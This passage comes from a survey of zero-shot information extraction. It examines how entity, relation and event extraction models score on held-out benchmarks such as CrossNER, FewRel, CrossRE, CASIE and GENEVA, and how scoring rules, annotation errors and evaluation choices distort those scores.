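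Removing the "miscellaneous" label should raise scores, because models do badly on it. GoLLIE's F1 for that label is 5.2 in the AI data and 30.8 in the literature data. The effect seems small for InstructUIE, whose CrossNER average was 49.4 in the original paper and 50.2 when Zhou and colleagues reran it, though they also changed the scoring script.

Larger changes can turn a dataset into a different test. *Probing Pre-trained Auto-regressive Language Models* removes types such as genre and rating from MIT Movie, merges directors and actors into "person", and merges film and song titles into "title". A model can score well on this version even if it can't tell directors from actors, a distinction the original schema requires.

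Renaming a type can matter as much as removing it, as GPT-4 showed when it improved with Yang and colleagues' clearer names. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, UniversalNER was given the sentence "I'm visiting Los Angeles next week" and returned "Los Angeles" for "city" but nothing for "place", "metropolis", "urban area" or "human settlement". They chose this example to illustrate the model's sensitivity to type names, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur.

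### Exact and partial matches

In the query "any asian cuisine around", UniversalNER returned "asian cuisine" as the cuisine. The annotators had marked only "asian", so exact matching counts the answer as wrong. Zhou and colleagues argue that exact matching underestimates zero-shot models for this reason, and they calculated a second set of scores with half credit for any answer that shares a word with the correct one:

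| Model | MIT Restaurant, exact | MIT Restaurant, partial | Average of seven, exact | Average of seven, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 32.8 | 40.1 | 47.5 | 50.9 |
| UniversalNER-7B | 31.7 | 40.3 | 53.4 | 56.7 |
| UniversalNER-7B with human annotations | 35.2 | 39.4 | 61.8 | 64.8 |

The averages rise by about three points for all three models, and their order stays the same. On MIT Restaurant, the order reverses. The model with human annotations is the best of the three under exact matching and the worst under partial matching. (One score in the original table looks like a mistake. UniversalNER-7B drops from 65.0 to 62.9 on CrossNER music, which shouldn't happen under a rule that only adds credit.)

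Near misses account for at most about a third of the 51-point gap on MIT Restaurant between zero-shot UniversalNER-7B and a version trained on the dataset. Half credit for near misses raised the zero-shot score by 8.6 points, so full credit would raise it by 17.2, from 31.7 to 48.9. The trained version scored 82.4 under exact matching. The remaining errors were entities the model missed altogether, entities it gave the wrong type and phrases that weren't entities.

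Near misses matter even less in some other tests. *Empirical Study of Zero-Shot NER with ChatGPT* (2023) found that over 80% of ChatGPT's errors on OntoNotes 4 were either wrong types or phrases that matched no entity in the reference answers, so partial credit for inexact boundaries wouldn't raise the score for them.

In *NERdME*, the effect of the scoring rule depends heavily on the entity type. The partial-match rule gives full credit if even one character overlaps. For conferences, the best zero-shot F1 is 77.4 under this rule and 47.6 under exact matching. For another type, the two scores are 87.3 and 86.2. The best fine-tuned models also score 24 points lower on conferences under exact matching, so training on labelled examples doesn't remove the difficulty of finding where a conference name begins and ends.

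### A placeholder counted as an entity

Zhou and colleagues found that InstructUIE's original scoring script counted "None", the correct output for a sentence without entities, as an entity in the reference answers when computing F1.

Counting "None" as an entity can greatly inflate scores when most texts contain no entities. Suppose 30 of 100 tweets contain a total of 40 entities. A model correctly returns "None" for the other 70 tweets and predicts 40 entities in the 30, of which 20 are correct. Precision and recall are both 20/40, so F1 should be 0.50. If the script counts each "None" as an entity, precision and recall both become 90/110, and F1 rises to 0.82.

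When Zhou and colleagues rescored the released InstructUIE model on the 20 datasets of its supervised test, its average fell from 85.2 to 81.2. On HarveyNER, which covers detailed locations in tweets and averages 0.4 entities per tweet, the score fell from 88.8 to 74.7. The zero-shot results were much less affected because CrossNER sentences contain more than five entities on average, so few sentences can have no entities.

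The error doesn't easily explain every change. WikiANN averages 1.4 entities per sentence, so probably few of its sentences contain none, yet InstructUIE's score on it fell from 85.1 to 64.5. The released model may differ from the one in the paper.

The correction also made the comparison with BERT-base less reliable, because Zhou and colleagues copied the BERT-base scores from the original paper without rescoring them. InstructUIE's average lead shrank from 5.1 points to 1.1. BERT-base's copied score on HarveyNER is 82.3, while the best specialised system that Wang, Zhou and colleagues list for that dataset scores 69.0. The same error probably inflated the BERT-base score, in which case InstructUIE's true lead is larger than 1.1 points.

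### Mistakes in the reference answers

F1 treats the human annotations as correct, but some of them contradict their own guidelines. Sainz and colleagues give the example of years in MultiNERD, which the guidelines count as "time" but the annotators didn't mark. GoLLIE's F1 for this type was 3.5. If it found every annotated time expression, that score would mean about 55 false predictions for each correct one.

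A user who wrote the same guideline would want the years and would prefer GoLLIE's output to that of a higher-scoring model that skipped them. The problem is also easy to miss because GoLLIE still scored 76.0 on MultiNERD overall.

Other labels are too loose for anyone to apply consistently. In MIT Movie, "plot" covers events such as a murder, characters such as zombies, and countries of origin, as in "British". GoLLIE's guideline describes a plot as a recurring concept, event or motif, which doesn't suggest that "British" belongs there. GoLLIE scored 5.1 F1 on this label. Sainz and colleagues also found the event spans in CASIE so inconsistent that they ignored exact boundaries when scoring them.

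A model can learn an unusual annotation convention, but not annotators' mistakes. ACE annotators mark pronouns such as "it" as facilities when they refer to one, while OntoNotes annotators don't. When Zhou and colleagues added the dataset's name to the prompt in training and testing, F1 for "facility" rose by 22.0 points. No such hint is available for a new dataset, but a written rule could replace it if the annotators followed that rule.

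### Six models on 15 entity datasets

Prompts, schemas and scoring rules differ so much between papers that running every model under the same conditions is more informative than comparing published scores. Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested six models on 15 datasets with exact matching and the same scoring code. CALON, GLiNER2 and GoLLIE received type names with short descriptions. The other three received only type names because their developers designed them that way. One of these three is GLiFormer, a 2026 extractor that, like GLiNER2, handles several tasks.

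| Model | CrossNER (5 datasets) | MIT (2) | Less used tests (5) | Personal information (3) | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALON | 67.8 | 62.3 | 56.6 | 58.5 | 61.5 |
| GLiFormer | 67.6 | 59.6 | 41.5 | 54.2 | 55.1 |
| GLiNER2 | 62.4 | 53.0 | 41.1 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| GoLLIE | 52.7 | 38.2 | 36.3 | 47.5 | 44.3 |
| InstructUIE | 48.5 | 66.9 | 30.8 | 44.8 | 44.3 |
| GNER | 63.1 | 50.6 | 29.3 | 26.1 | 42.8 |

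InstructUIE's MIT average is not a zero-shot score, because the released model was trained on both MIT datasets. The less used tests are two sets of scientific papers from SciER, biomedical abstracts from BioRED, texts in unusual genres from GENTLE, and measurements from MeasEval.

Every model scores lower on the less used tests than on CrossNER, but the drop ranges from 11 points for CALON to 34 for GNER. GNER is the best of the four older baselines on CrossNER and, if InstructUIE is excluded, the second-best on MIT, but it comes last over all 15 datasets. Its scores on individual datasets range from 71.1 on CrossNER music to 3.9 on MeasEval.

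### Why scores fall outside CrossNER

The simplest explanation is that the other tests are harder. One model's scores can vary widely between datasets. *The Million-Label NER* (2026) tested four sizes of a GLiNER model on 19 datasets, and they scored 76.6 to 80.0 on WikiNEuRal but only 10.6 to 15.0 on HarveyNER. Larger versions scored little better than smaller ones on HarveyNER and on FabNER, a manufacturing dataset, which the paper takes as a sign that these tasks are inherently difficult.

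Supervised results suggest that HarveyNER and FabNER are hard mainly for a model that hasn't seen how their annotators label entities. After training on both datasets, InstructUIE scored 74.7 on HarveyNER and 78.4 on FabNER, even with the corrected script. The less used tests in the CALON comparison may be hard for the same reason, but that comparison includes no model trained on them, so it doesn't show what score is attainable.

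Difficulty alone also can't easily explain why the ranking changes. GNER is ten points ahead of GoLLIE on CrossNER, seven behind on the less used tests and 21 behind on personal information. Type descriptions account for the change on the less used tests, where GoLLIE scores only 19.2 when given only the type names, but not for the gap on personal information, where it still scores 44.7 without descriptions.

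Another possible cause is that researchers have gradually tuned their methods to CrossNER. *Just Pass Twice* calls CrossNER and the MIT datasets established benchmarks and evaluates only on them, *GLiNER2* uses CrossNER for its entity results, and *SAM-NER* analyses its method's strengths and weaknesses in each CrossNER domain. If developers keep the changes that raise their CrossNER scores, their methods can end up fitted to its texts and annotation rules without ever being trained on it.

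GLiFormer's and GNER's results both fit this explanation. GLiFormer is level with CALON on CrossNER but 15 points behind on the less used tests. However, GNER's training data, Pile-NER, contains nearly all of CrossNER's type names, which could produce the same pattern without any tuning. Annotating new Wikipedia sentences under the CrossNER rules would be one way to check. If models scored much lower on those than on the original sentences, tuning or contamination would be the likely cause.

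Wang, Xiao and colleagues also have an interest in CALON doing well. They chose the 15 datasets, supplied the descriptions and ran their competitors' models. When the models that accept descriptions receive them, CALON has the highest score on 12 datasets, including two ties. With names alone, it leads on eight, and GLiFormer overtakes it on CrossNER. In these runs, GoLLIE and GNER score well below their developers' published results.

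This interest gives more reason to doubt the size of CALON's lead than the other models' drops in score. Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested each model with the same code on every dataset, and GLiNER2 scored higher on CrossNER in their tests than in its own paper. If GNER's developers are right that it should score higher on the usual seven datasets, its drop on the others would be even larger. However, GNER's input format, which separates punctuation from words, may be poorly suited to personal data such as email addresses.

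CALON's scores come from a single training run because repeating the training and full evaluation would have been too expensive. Sainz and colleagues reported standard deviations of 0.2 to 3.2 points across datasets for GoLLIE-7B's scores on the seven-dataset test. CALON's 0.2-point lead over GLiFormer on CrossNER could therefore easily disappear in another run, but its 15-point lead on the less used tests is much too large to disappear that way.

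## Does transfer extend to relations and events?

Most of the evidence so far concerns entities. Relations and events have more parts to get right. Few researchers have tested their extraction on held-out data, and the scores are much lower than for entities.

### Five relations drawn at random

The usual zero-shot test for relations uses two datasets, FewRel and Wiki-ZSL, which contain Wikipedia sentences labeled with relations from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. Researchers draw a few relations at random, often five, remove all their examples from the training data, and test the model on those examples. Some draws are easier than others, since "mother" is harder to tell from "spouse" than from "military rank". Researchers therefore repeat the draw, usually with five random seeds, and average the scores.

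In its basic form, the test holds out only relations. The training examples come from the same dataset, so the model has already trained on Wikipedia sentences in the same style. A random draw can also hold out "mother" but leave "child" in the training data. In that case, the model has trained on many sentences about parents and children, and only the relation's name and direction are new.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues used a stricter version for InstructUIE. They left both datasets out of training, trained on six other relation datasets, and chose test relations whose labels did not appear in the training data. That data could still include similar relations. Training on "place of birth", for example, would probably help with an unseen relation like "residence".

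InstructUIE scored 39.6 on FewRel and 35.2 on Wiki-ZSL, three to six points more than ZETT, the best earlier system. ChatGPT scored only 10.0 and 13.1, although its average on the seven entity datasets had been higher than InstructUIE's. InstructUIE averaged 68.0 on eight relation datasets it had trained on, about 30 points above its held-out scores, though the datasets differ.

Five relations also make a short schema, and a random guess among them is right a fifth of the time, compared with one time in 15 for a schema of 15. *GLiDRE* (2025) presents a small relation model that beat GPT-4o with five unseen relations, but its scores fell faster than those of specialised models as the number of relations grew. The paper attributes this partly to the model scoring each relation separately, which makes similar relations hard to tell apart. Scoring types separately also lowered CALON's score on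 entities by eight points.

### What the training texts have in common with the test

Gui, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *InstructIE*, compared training sets on the same two datasets. They built their own training set automatically from Wikipedia and Wikidata. First they matched names in Wikipedia paragraphs to Wikidata entries and kept the Wikidata relations that suited the paragraph's topic. Then a language model added missing relations, and a second model discarded any the text didn't support. The training set covers 123 relations in English and Chinese.

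They compared the English part with NYT10, a news dataset with 24 relations, and the Chinese part with DuIE 2.0, which has 49 relations and which human annotators had checked:

| Training data | Base model | FewRel | Wiki-ZSL | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYT10 | LLaMA2-13B | 19.3 | 12.5 | 15.9 |
| InstructIE, English | LLaMA2-13B | 22.5 | 25.0 | 23.7 |
| DuIE 2.0 | Baichuan2-13B | 17.2 | 21.6 | 19.4 |
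| InstructIE, Chinese | Baichuan2-13B | 23.7 | 21.7 | 22.7 |

Gui, Qiao and colleagues attribute InstructIE's advantage over NYT10 to better annotations. But InstructIE takes its texts and relations from the same sources as the two test datasets, while NYT10 consists of news and has a fifth as many relations. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences explains the advantage. The English data yields gains of 12.5 points on Wiki-ZSL and 3.2 on FewRel, while the Chinese data yields almost no gain on Wiki-ZSL.

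Familiar text explains the Chinese results less well. A model tuned only on Chinese relations scored within about a point of the one tuned on English, although the base models differ. B2NER's Chinese-only variant had a similar result for entities. The Chinese labels may cover the same meanings as the English ones in both cases, and the relation labels in both languages come from the same database.

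### Naming a relation and deciding whether there is one

As *GLiDRE* notes, FewRel and Wiki-ZSL mostly have one candidate pair per sentence, so the task is close to choosing a relation label for a pair already known to be related. Other tests, such as those in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), give both entities in the prompt, which for four of the datasets can also include their types. If one entity is a person and the other a city, the types alone rule out "mother" and "spouse".

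In ordinary text, most pairs of entities are unrelated. A passage with *n* entities has *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, so six entities make 30 pairs, of which perhaps three are related. Suppose a model names the relation correctly for 80% of related pairs. If it also reports a relation for one in ten of the 27 unrelated pairs, its F1 is 0.55. If it does so for half of them, its F1 is 0.25. In both cases, the model would score 80% on a test that included only the three related pairs.

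The tests in *Structured Semantic Information Helps Retrieve Better Examples for In-Context Learning* (2026) reflect this. The model receives one example of each of five relations, and the right answer is "none of them" in 97% of the TACRED cases and 95% of the FewRel cases.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues measured both abilities in the CALON evaluation. They compared CALON with GLiREL, a small model that matches pairs of entities with relation names. *GLiNER-Relex* (2026) credits GLiREL with the best results on FewRel and Wiki-ZSL when it appeared. Both models received the correct entities in 18 tests:

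| Model | Accuracy on related pairs | F1 on all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GLiREL | 40% | 2.6 |
| CALON | 79% | 49.8 |

GLiREL identifies the relation half as often as CALON does, but when it must also reject unrelated pairs, its score is about a twentieth of CALON's. Wang, Xiao and colleagues found that its precision was low because it reported relations for a great many unrelated pairs.

Both models' accuracies are slightly inflated because two of the 18 tests have only one relation type, so any model gets 100% on them. Without those two, CALON's accuracy is 76% and GLiREL's is about 33%. The F1 averages include four sets of product and restaurant reviews and three tests of links between pronouns, mentions or events. On the 11 conventional relation tests alone, CALON's average F1 is 42.6 and GLiREL's is 4.1.

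GLiREL's result also depends on a threshold, the minimum score at which it reports a relation. Wang, Xiao and colleagues chose this threshold on REBEL, another relation dataset, where GLiREL reached only 18.1. A threshold fitted to each test dataset would probably have improved its result, but a customer without labelled data couldn't fit one. The researchers fitted CALON's threshold on REBEL too, but CALON had also trained on REBEL texts, so the comparison may exaggerate how much better CALON is at rejecting pairs in unfamiliar text.

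### CrossRE by domain

CrossRE is a better test of ordinary relation extraction because its sentences contain many candidate pairs. It uses one schema of 17 relations for news and the five CrossNER subjects. The table shows F1. In the first column of scores, CALON received the correct entities, while in the others each model had to find them itself.

| Subject | CALON, entities given | CALON | GLiFormer | GLiNER2 | GoLLIE | InstructUIE |
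|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 33.6 | 24.6 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| Literature | 48.2 | 35.0 | 9.1 | 15.3 | 15.5 | 3.2 |
| Music | 51.6 | 40.1 | 7.6 | 8.3 | 10.3 | 3.4 |
| News | 61.9 | 58.4 | 22.0 | 20.0 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| Politics | 40.4 | 32.6 | 7.3 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Science | 36.8 | 25.5 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| Average | 45.4 | 36.0 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 7.8 | 3.8 |

GLiREL, which can't find entities itself, averaged 3.6 with the correct entities.

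CALON loses only about nine points when it has to find the entities itself, so most of its errors concern the relations. Its scores also vary a lot between subjects under the same schema. CALON, GLiFormer and GLiNER2 all did best on news. GoLLIE did worst on news, although it was trained mostly on news text, so training on a domain doesn't guarantee good results in it.

GLiFormer and CALON both score about 68 on entities in CrossNER, but on relations in the same five subjects, GLiFormer averages 8.3 and CALON 31.6. Part of that gap comes from the relation definitions in CALON's prompt, since GLiFormer accepts only relation names. With names alone, CALON still averages 20.3. A good score on a held-out entity dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model will extract relations well from similar text.

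InstructUIE's average of 3.8 is also a tenth of its score on FewRel. Several differences could contribute to the drop. CrossRE has 17 relations instead of five, some with vague names such as "role", and its sentences contain many unrelated pairs. Wang, Xiao and colleagues also used their own prompts and ran the released model, which isn't the version tested on FewRel. The drop is too large to attribute to any one of these differences without a further experiment.

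CALON's scores do not clearly show transfer to unseen relations. Its synthetic training data contains about 54,000 relation names, and its developers checked for overlap with the test data only for entity types. Many of CrossRE's 17 relations probably have close equivalents in the training data.

### Why a new event schema is harder

Names in English text are usually easy to spot under any schema because they are capitalized. Event triggers are mostly ordinary verbs and nouns. The survey *Event Extraction in Large Language Model* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) also lists phrases such as "blew up" and split phrases such as "set ... off". One event can also be nested inside another, as in "the announcement of a merger". A new schema changes which of these words and phrases count as triggers.

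Each new event type also brings its own roles. The text that fills a role may be far from the trigger, or may be a pronoun whose meaning depends on an earlier sentence. One person can fill two roles in the same event, and a role such as "victim" may accept only certain types of entity.

An error in one part of an extraction can also lower the score on another. In the invented sentence about Marta Ruiz, the event "end of employment" has the trigger "resigned" and three arguments: Marta Ruiz, Orbin and May. Suppose a model finds all three arguments but returns "resigned from" as the trigger. Under strict end-to-end scoring, an argument counts only if it belongs to a correct trigger, so the extra word reduces the model's argument F1 from 1 to 0.

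### GoLLIE on CASIE and WikiEvents

Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested InstructUIE on held-out entities and relations but not on held-out events. Sainz and colleagues tested events on two datasets, CASIE and WikiEvents. CASIE contains cybersecurity news and has five event types. The WikiEvents schema largely overlaps with those of two training datasets, ACE 2005 and RAMS. The table compares GoLLIE-7B with its baseline, which had no guidelines. Both models trained on ACE 2005, so their scores on it show how well they perform with labelled examples.

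| Test | Baseline | GoLLIE-7B |
|---|---|---|
| CASIE, event types | 33.9 | 59.3 |
| CASIE, arguments | 47.9 | 50.0 |
| WikiEvents, events | 47.5 | 43.0 |
| WikiEvents, arguments | 51.6 | 51.9 |
| ACE 2005, events (in training) | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| ACE 2005, arguments (in training) | 65.9 | 66.0 |

Guidelines raised the event score on CASIE by 25 points. The type "vulnerability patch" improved most visibly, from 27.7 to 70.5, once the prompt included its definition (a company releasing an update to fix a weakness). On WikiEvents, where most types were already familiar, guidelines lowered the event score. They made little difference to argument scores on either dataset.

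The CASIE score of 59.3 covers only event types, because Sainz and colleagues ignored the exact trigger span. They also accepted partial matches for arguments. When Wang, Xiao and colleagues required the exact trigger in 2026, GoLLIE scored 10.1. The 2026 prompts also lacked example mentions, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole difference.

It could explain most of it, though. Parekh, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *DiCoRe*, scored the same output both ways. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, prompted in several steps, scored 66.6 on CASIE for event types alone but 16.6 when the trigger also had to match. In their sample, 54.6% of CASIE's triggers have more than one word, compared with at most 8.5% in the five other event datasets they examined. Exact matching on CASIE therefore mostly measures whether a model chooses the same phrase boundaries as the annotators.

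The more generous score doesn't seem to be stable either. Parekh, Mehta and colleagues also ran GoLLIE-7B on CASIE and two other held-out datasets. It averaged 15.3 across the three for event types alone, so even with scores of 0 on the other two, it scored at most 46 on CASIE, 13 points below the published result. Their sample contained only 50 CASIE documents, and they may have used different prompts.

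### Arguments from start to finish

The CALON evaluation is the strictest of these event tests, because the model must first find the triggers, and each argument must match in trigger, event type, span and role. The table gives CALON's F1 on triggers, on arguments given the correct triggers, and on arguments end to end, followed by the end-to-end scores of two other models.

| Dataset and text | CALON, triggers | CALON, arguments with triggers given | CALON, end to end | GoLLIE, end to end | InstructUIE, end to end |
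|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIE, cybersecurity news | 33.8 | 37.9 | 14.9 | 3.2 | 49.4 |
| MLEE, biomedical abstracts | 52.0 | 11.8 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| M2E2, news | 9.2 | 30.9 | 3.6 | 18.3 | 0.0 |
| MAILEX, emails | 9.3 | 23.9 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SENTiVENT, business news | 14.7 | 37.7 | 7.6 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| SPEED++, posts about mpox | 41.0 | 46.9 | 22.1 | 7.6 | 18.3 |
| SPEED++, posts about Zika | 42.0 | 56.8 | 25.5 | 14.6 | 26.5 |
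| Average without CASIE | 28.0 | 34.7 | 10.9 | 7.3 | 8.4 |

InstructUIE was trained on CASIE, so the last row excludes that dataset. The best remaining average is CALON's 10.9, and GLiNER2 averages only 3.3. None of these models would be much use to a customer who needs complete event records under a new schema.

CALON's columns show how errors carry forward. Multiplying its trigger score by its argument score roughly estimates its end-to-end score. For the mpox posts, 0.41 × 0.47 is 0.19, close to the actual 0.22. For the emails, 0.09 × 0.24 is 0.02, which matches the actual score. A model that is mediocre at both steps is therefore poor at the whole task. The weak step also differs between datasets, since CALON finds about half of the triggers but few of the arguments on MLEE, while on business news it has more trouble with the triggers.

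Some of the very low scores may reflect the test set-up. InstructUIE scored 77.1 on triggers in ACE 2005, which it was trained on, but 0.0 on triggers in M2E2, which uses ACE event types. With the correct event types in the prompt, it scored 50.2 on M2E2's arguments. A score of exactly zero on familiar types looks more like a problem with the prompt or label names than a failure to recognise events such as attacks or arrests.

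### GENEVA's unseen event types

None of these tests separates new event types from new kinds of text. *GENEVA* (Parekh, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) provides a test of argument extraction that does. It takes its event types from suitable situations in FrameNet, a database that also lists each situation's participants and the words that evoke it. The participants became roles and the words became triggers. After two experts had filtered and merged the roles, the dataset had 115 event types and 220 roles, compared with 33 and 22 in ACE.

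Two of GENEVA's test suites hold out event types. In the zero-shot suite, a model trains on one to ten of the most frequent types and is tested on 105 others. The training set always has 450 sentences, so adding types doesn't add data. In the cross-type suite, a model trains on one broad category of events and is tested on all the others. Parekh, Hsu and colleagues averaged the results over five samples and gave the models the correct triggers.

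The best model was DEGREE, which fills in a template sentence for each event. BERT_QA, which answers a question about each role, came second.

| Training types | DEGREE | BERT_QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 event type | 24.1 | 5.1 |
| 5 event types | 34.7 | 21.5 |
| 10 event types | 39.4 | 24.2 |
| One broad category | 27.9 | 11.2 |

Training DEGREE on ten event types instead of one, with the same number of sentences, raised its F1 by 15 points. So variety helps with events too, though ten types are also more likely than one to include a type related to a test type. The low score in the last row suggests that such related types matter.

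New event types often have roles that models have already seen in training. GENEVA has about four roles per event type, or roughly 457 in total, but only 220 different role names, so each name occurs in about two event types on average. The more recent *Learning to Generate and Extract* (2026) scores seen and unseen roles separately. For models trained on RAMS and tested on WikiEvents, it also removes the event types that the two datasets share.

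In GENEVA, 37% of roles can take arguments that are not entities. For example, the cause of a building's destruction can be "the subsequent explosions", which ACE would not accept as an argument. With 400 training examples, DEGREE scored 54.5 on entity roles and 39.9 on the others. Parekh, Hsu and colleagues attribute the gap to the other roles being more abstract and having longer spans. In a similar zero-shot test on ACE, where all arguments are entities, DEGREE scored 53.3. Tests based on ACE therefore probably overestimate how well models handle unfamiliar events in general.

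GENEVA still looks difficult in later work. *One Small and One Large for Document-level Event Argument Extraction* (2024) found that adding other event datasets to the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model didn't improve its results on GENEVA, and attributes this to the many similar event types. *Adaptive Schema-aware Event Extraction with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) required systems to find the relevant schema before extracting whole events. GPT-4-turbo's score ranged from 0.07 with the weakest search method to 0.34 with stronger ones. GENEVA's developers warn that the dataset doesn't mark every event, so an end-to-end test can penalise correct answers. GENEVA is also part of CALON's training data, so it can't serve as a held-out test for that model.

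### Which findings on entities carry over

The benefit of training on varied types carries over best. In addition to the GENEVA results, Parekh, Mehta and colleagues tested two versions of DEGREE, each on five datasets it hadn't been trained on. The version trained on ACE, which has 33 event types, averaged 11.0 for identifying triggers and assigning them the right type, while the version trained on MAVEN, which has 168, averaged 25.0. The comparison is rough because only four of the five test datasets were the same for both versions.

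Training on a large number of types can also lead a model to choose types that are too narrow. *Towards Event Extraction with Massive Types* (2025) trained a model on a very large event schema and tested it on ACE 2005. The model located triggers slightly better than three general-purpose models but classified them less accurately than all three (13.2, against 15.6 for the best). According to the paper, this was because it often chose a type narrower than any in ACE. Entity models more often make the opposite mistake, returning "person" when the schema requires "scientist".

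Written definitions matter more for relations than for entities, because relation names are less self-explanatory. For events, the evidence is mixed. *Instruction-Tuning LLMs for Event Extraction with Annotation Guidelines* (2025) reports that guidelines improved transfer between event schemas and helped with rare event types. In contrast, guidelines helped GoLLIE on CASIE's events but not on WikiEvents.

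The effect of more training data also differs by task. When Wang, Xiao and colleagues increased CALON's training set from 100,000 to 500,000 examples, relation extraction improved by about eight points and entity extraction by about five. Event argument extraction changed less, and improved by about two points only when they used the full 3.1 million examples. They trained the model only once on each amount of data.

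The biggest difference is that a familiar schema helps little with events. On ACE 2004, an entity model trained on ACE 2005 came within seven points of a fully trained one. GoLLIE had also trained on ACE 2005, but its event score fell from 72.2 there to 43.0 on WikiEvents, and to 38.3 on M2E2 in the 2026 rerun. The texts in WikiEvents and M2E2 differ more from ACE 2005 than those in ACE 2004 do, and the 2026 rerun also used different prompts. Even so, training on the test's event types clearly doesn't secure the kind of score that it can for entities.

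## Do general-purpose models need extraction training to handle a new schema?

A customer with a new schema can write its type names and definitions into a prompt for a general-purpose model and skip extraction training. In 2024, prompted GPT-4 scored lower than the extraction-trained B2NER-7B on the usual entity test. General-purpose models have since become much stronger, but extraction-trained models have also improved, because researchers have better base models to start from and better models to annotate their training data.

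### One model with and without extraction training

The fairest way to measure the value of extraction training is to test the same model with and without it. Three papers allow a rough version of this comparison for Qwen3, a family of open models from 2025. The table gives F1 on CrossNER, with the averages in the second row calculated from the five domain scores.

| Model | Source | Prompted, without extraction training | With extraction training |
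|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | *Just Pass Twice*, 2026 | 57.4 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | *A Reasoning Paradigm for Named Entity Recognition*, 2025 | 66.1 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Li and colleagues, 2025 | 29.4 | 62.2 |

Training helped every time, but the gain ranges from 9 to 33 points, mostly because the papers report different scores for the untrained model. Qwen3-8B scores 66.1 in one paper and 29.4 in another, presumably because the prompts or the scripts that read the answers differ. In the last row, MR-UIE may have had an easier test than its rivals. Li and colleagues, who built it, list only the politics and music domains as test data, but the scores they give for GPT-4 and InstructUIE match published averages over all five domains.

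The gain also depends on the dataset. In *A Reasoning Paradigm for Named Entity Recognition*, training raised Qwen3-8B's score on CrossNER literature from 58.0 to 69.4 but left its score on MIT Restaurant almost unchanged (57.4 to 56.8). Training also makes it possible to use a smaller model. A trained 1.7-billion-parameter version averaged 65.1 on the seven-dataset test, about the same as the untrained 8-billion-parameter model's 65.4.

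### Frontier models with only a prompt

*Just Pass Twice* reports that GPT-5 scored 67.1 on CrossNER politics, ten points below the paper's own 8-billion-parameter tagger. This is weak evidence about GPT-5's ability. The prompt template came from the 2023 paper on GPT-3.5 by Ye, Chen and colleagues, and ChatGPT had scored 68.5 on the same dataset with a prompt from that paper. Even Qwen3-8B scored 71.9 in the other comparison. GPT-5 is very unlikely to be worse than these models at recognising politicians, so the prompt, or annotation rules missing from it, probably lowered its score.

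In *SMADE-IE*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested several newer models with type definitions in the prompt. Their method involves no training and divides the work among "agents", separate calls to the same model with different instructions. The first agent picks the types that seem to occur in the sentence and rates how difficult the sentence is. For an easy sentence, a second agent extracts everything at once and a third checks the result. For a harder one, a separate agent looks for each selected type, and another looks for types the first agent may have missed.

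If several agents claim the same phrase for different types, each writes an argument that cites evidence in the sentence. A small scoring model measures how well the sentence supports each argument. The two best arguments then go through up to three rounds of attacks on each other's evidence. Support adds to a number α and attacks add to a number β, so the confidence in a type is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

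The debate ends early if one type is clearly ahead or the numbers stop changing.

The table gives exact-match F1 on 200 sentences each from OntoNotes, for entities, and SemEval-2010, for relations.

| Model | OntoNotes, one question per type | OntoNotes, one prompt | OntoNotes, SMADE-IE | SemEval, one prompt | SemEval, SMADE-IE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25.7 | 43.1 | 52.1 | 9.9 | 16.8 |
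| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.7 | 57.4 | 71.0 | 15.4 | 18.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.6 | 66.8 | 69.7 | 15.6 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 21.0 | 68.8 | 73.0 | 21.6 | 23.7 |

On OntoNotes, each of the three newer models scored higher with a single prompt than GPT-3.5 did with the full set of agents. The agents still helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro a lot, but they added only three or four points for Claude and Gemini. The sample contains about 260 entities, so a three-point gap corresponds to roughly eight of them.

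Asking about each type separately worked badly with every model. A sentence in this sample contains about one of the 18 types on average, so the correct answer to most of the questions is empty. UniversalNER did better with separate questions, but it had trained on thousands of empty answers.

On OntoNotes, prompted frontier models seem to have overtaken small models with extraction training. Gemini scored 68.8, against 44.2 for the 8-billion-parameter model from *A Reasoning Paradigm for Named Entity Recognition* and 43.1 for the smaller *Just Pass Twice* tagger, neither of which was trained on the dataset. Gemini's true lead is probably smaller than 25 points. GPT-3.5 scored 43.1 in this test but 29.7 in the UniversalNER evaluation, so the sample and prompts may account for about half of that lead. OntoNotes may also have been in the frontier models' pretraining data.

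Relations remain difficult to extract in these tests. On SemEval, no model reached 24, though giving credit for partly correct spans raises Gemini's single-prompt score from 21.6 to 37.3. Newer models also didn't reliably improve results for extracting entities and relations together. On CoNLL04, a news dataset, SMADE-IE scored 44.7 with GPT-3.5, 43.7 with Gemini, 44.6 with Claude and 53.0 with DeepSeek. All three newer models already have successors, so these scores don't show the limit of what prompting can achieve in late 2026.

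### What written reasoning adds

*LA-RL* (You, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared general-purpose models that write out their reasoning before answering with versions that answer directly, using the scientific papers of SciER. On test papers unlike the training papers, F1 for relation extraction was 20.9 for DeepSeek-V3 and 28.0 for its reasoning counterpart, R1. With reasoning, Kimi-K2's score also rose, from 30.0 to 34.2, but Qwen3-Max's fell from 32.6 to 31.8.

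Other researchers train models to reason specifically about extraction. *A Reasoning Paradigm for Named Entity Recognition* introduces ReasoningNER, a model trained on Pile-NER passages that DeepSeek-R1 re-annotated with an explanation for each entity. The researchers discarded examples with badly formed answers or unexplained entities. Qwen3-32B then graded the reasoning from 0 to 10, and a threshold of 9 left 45,787 examples. ReasoningNER learned to write its reasoning before the entities.

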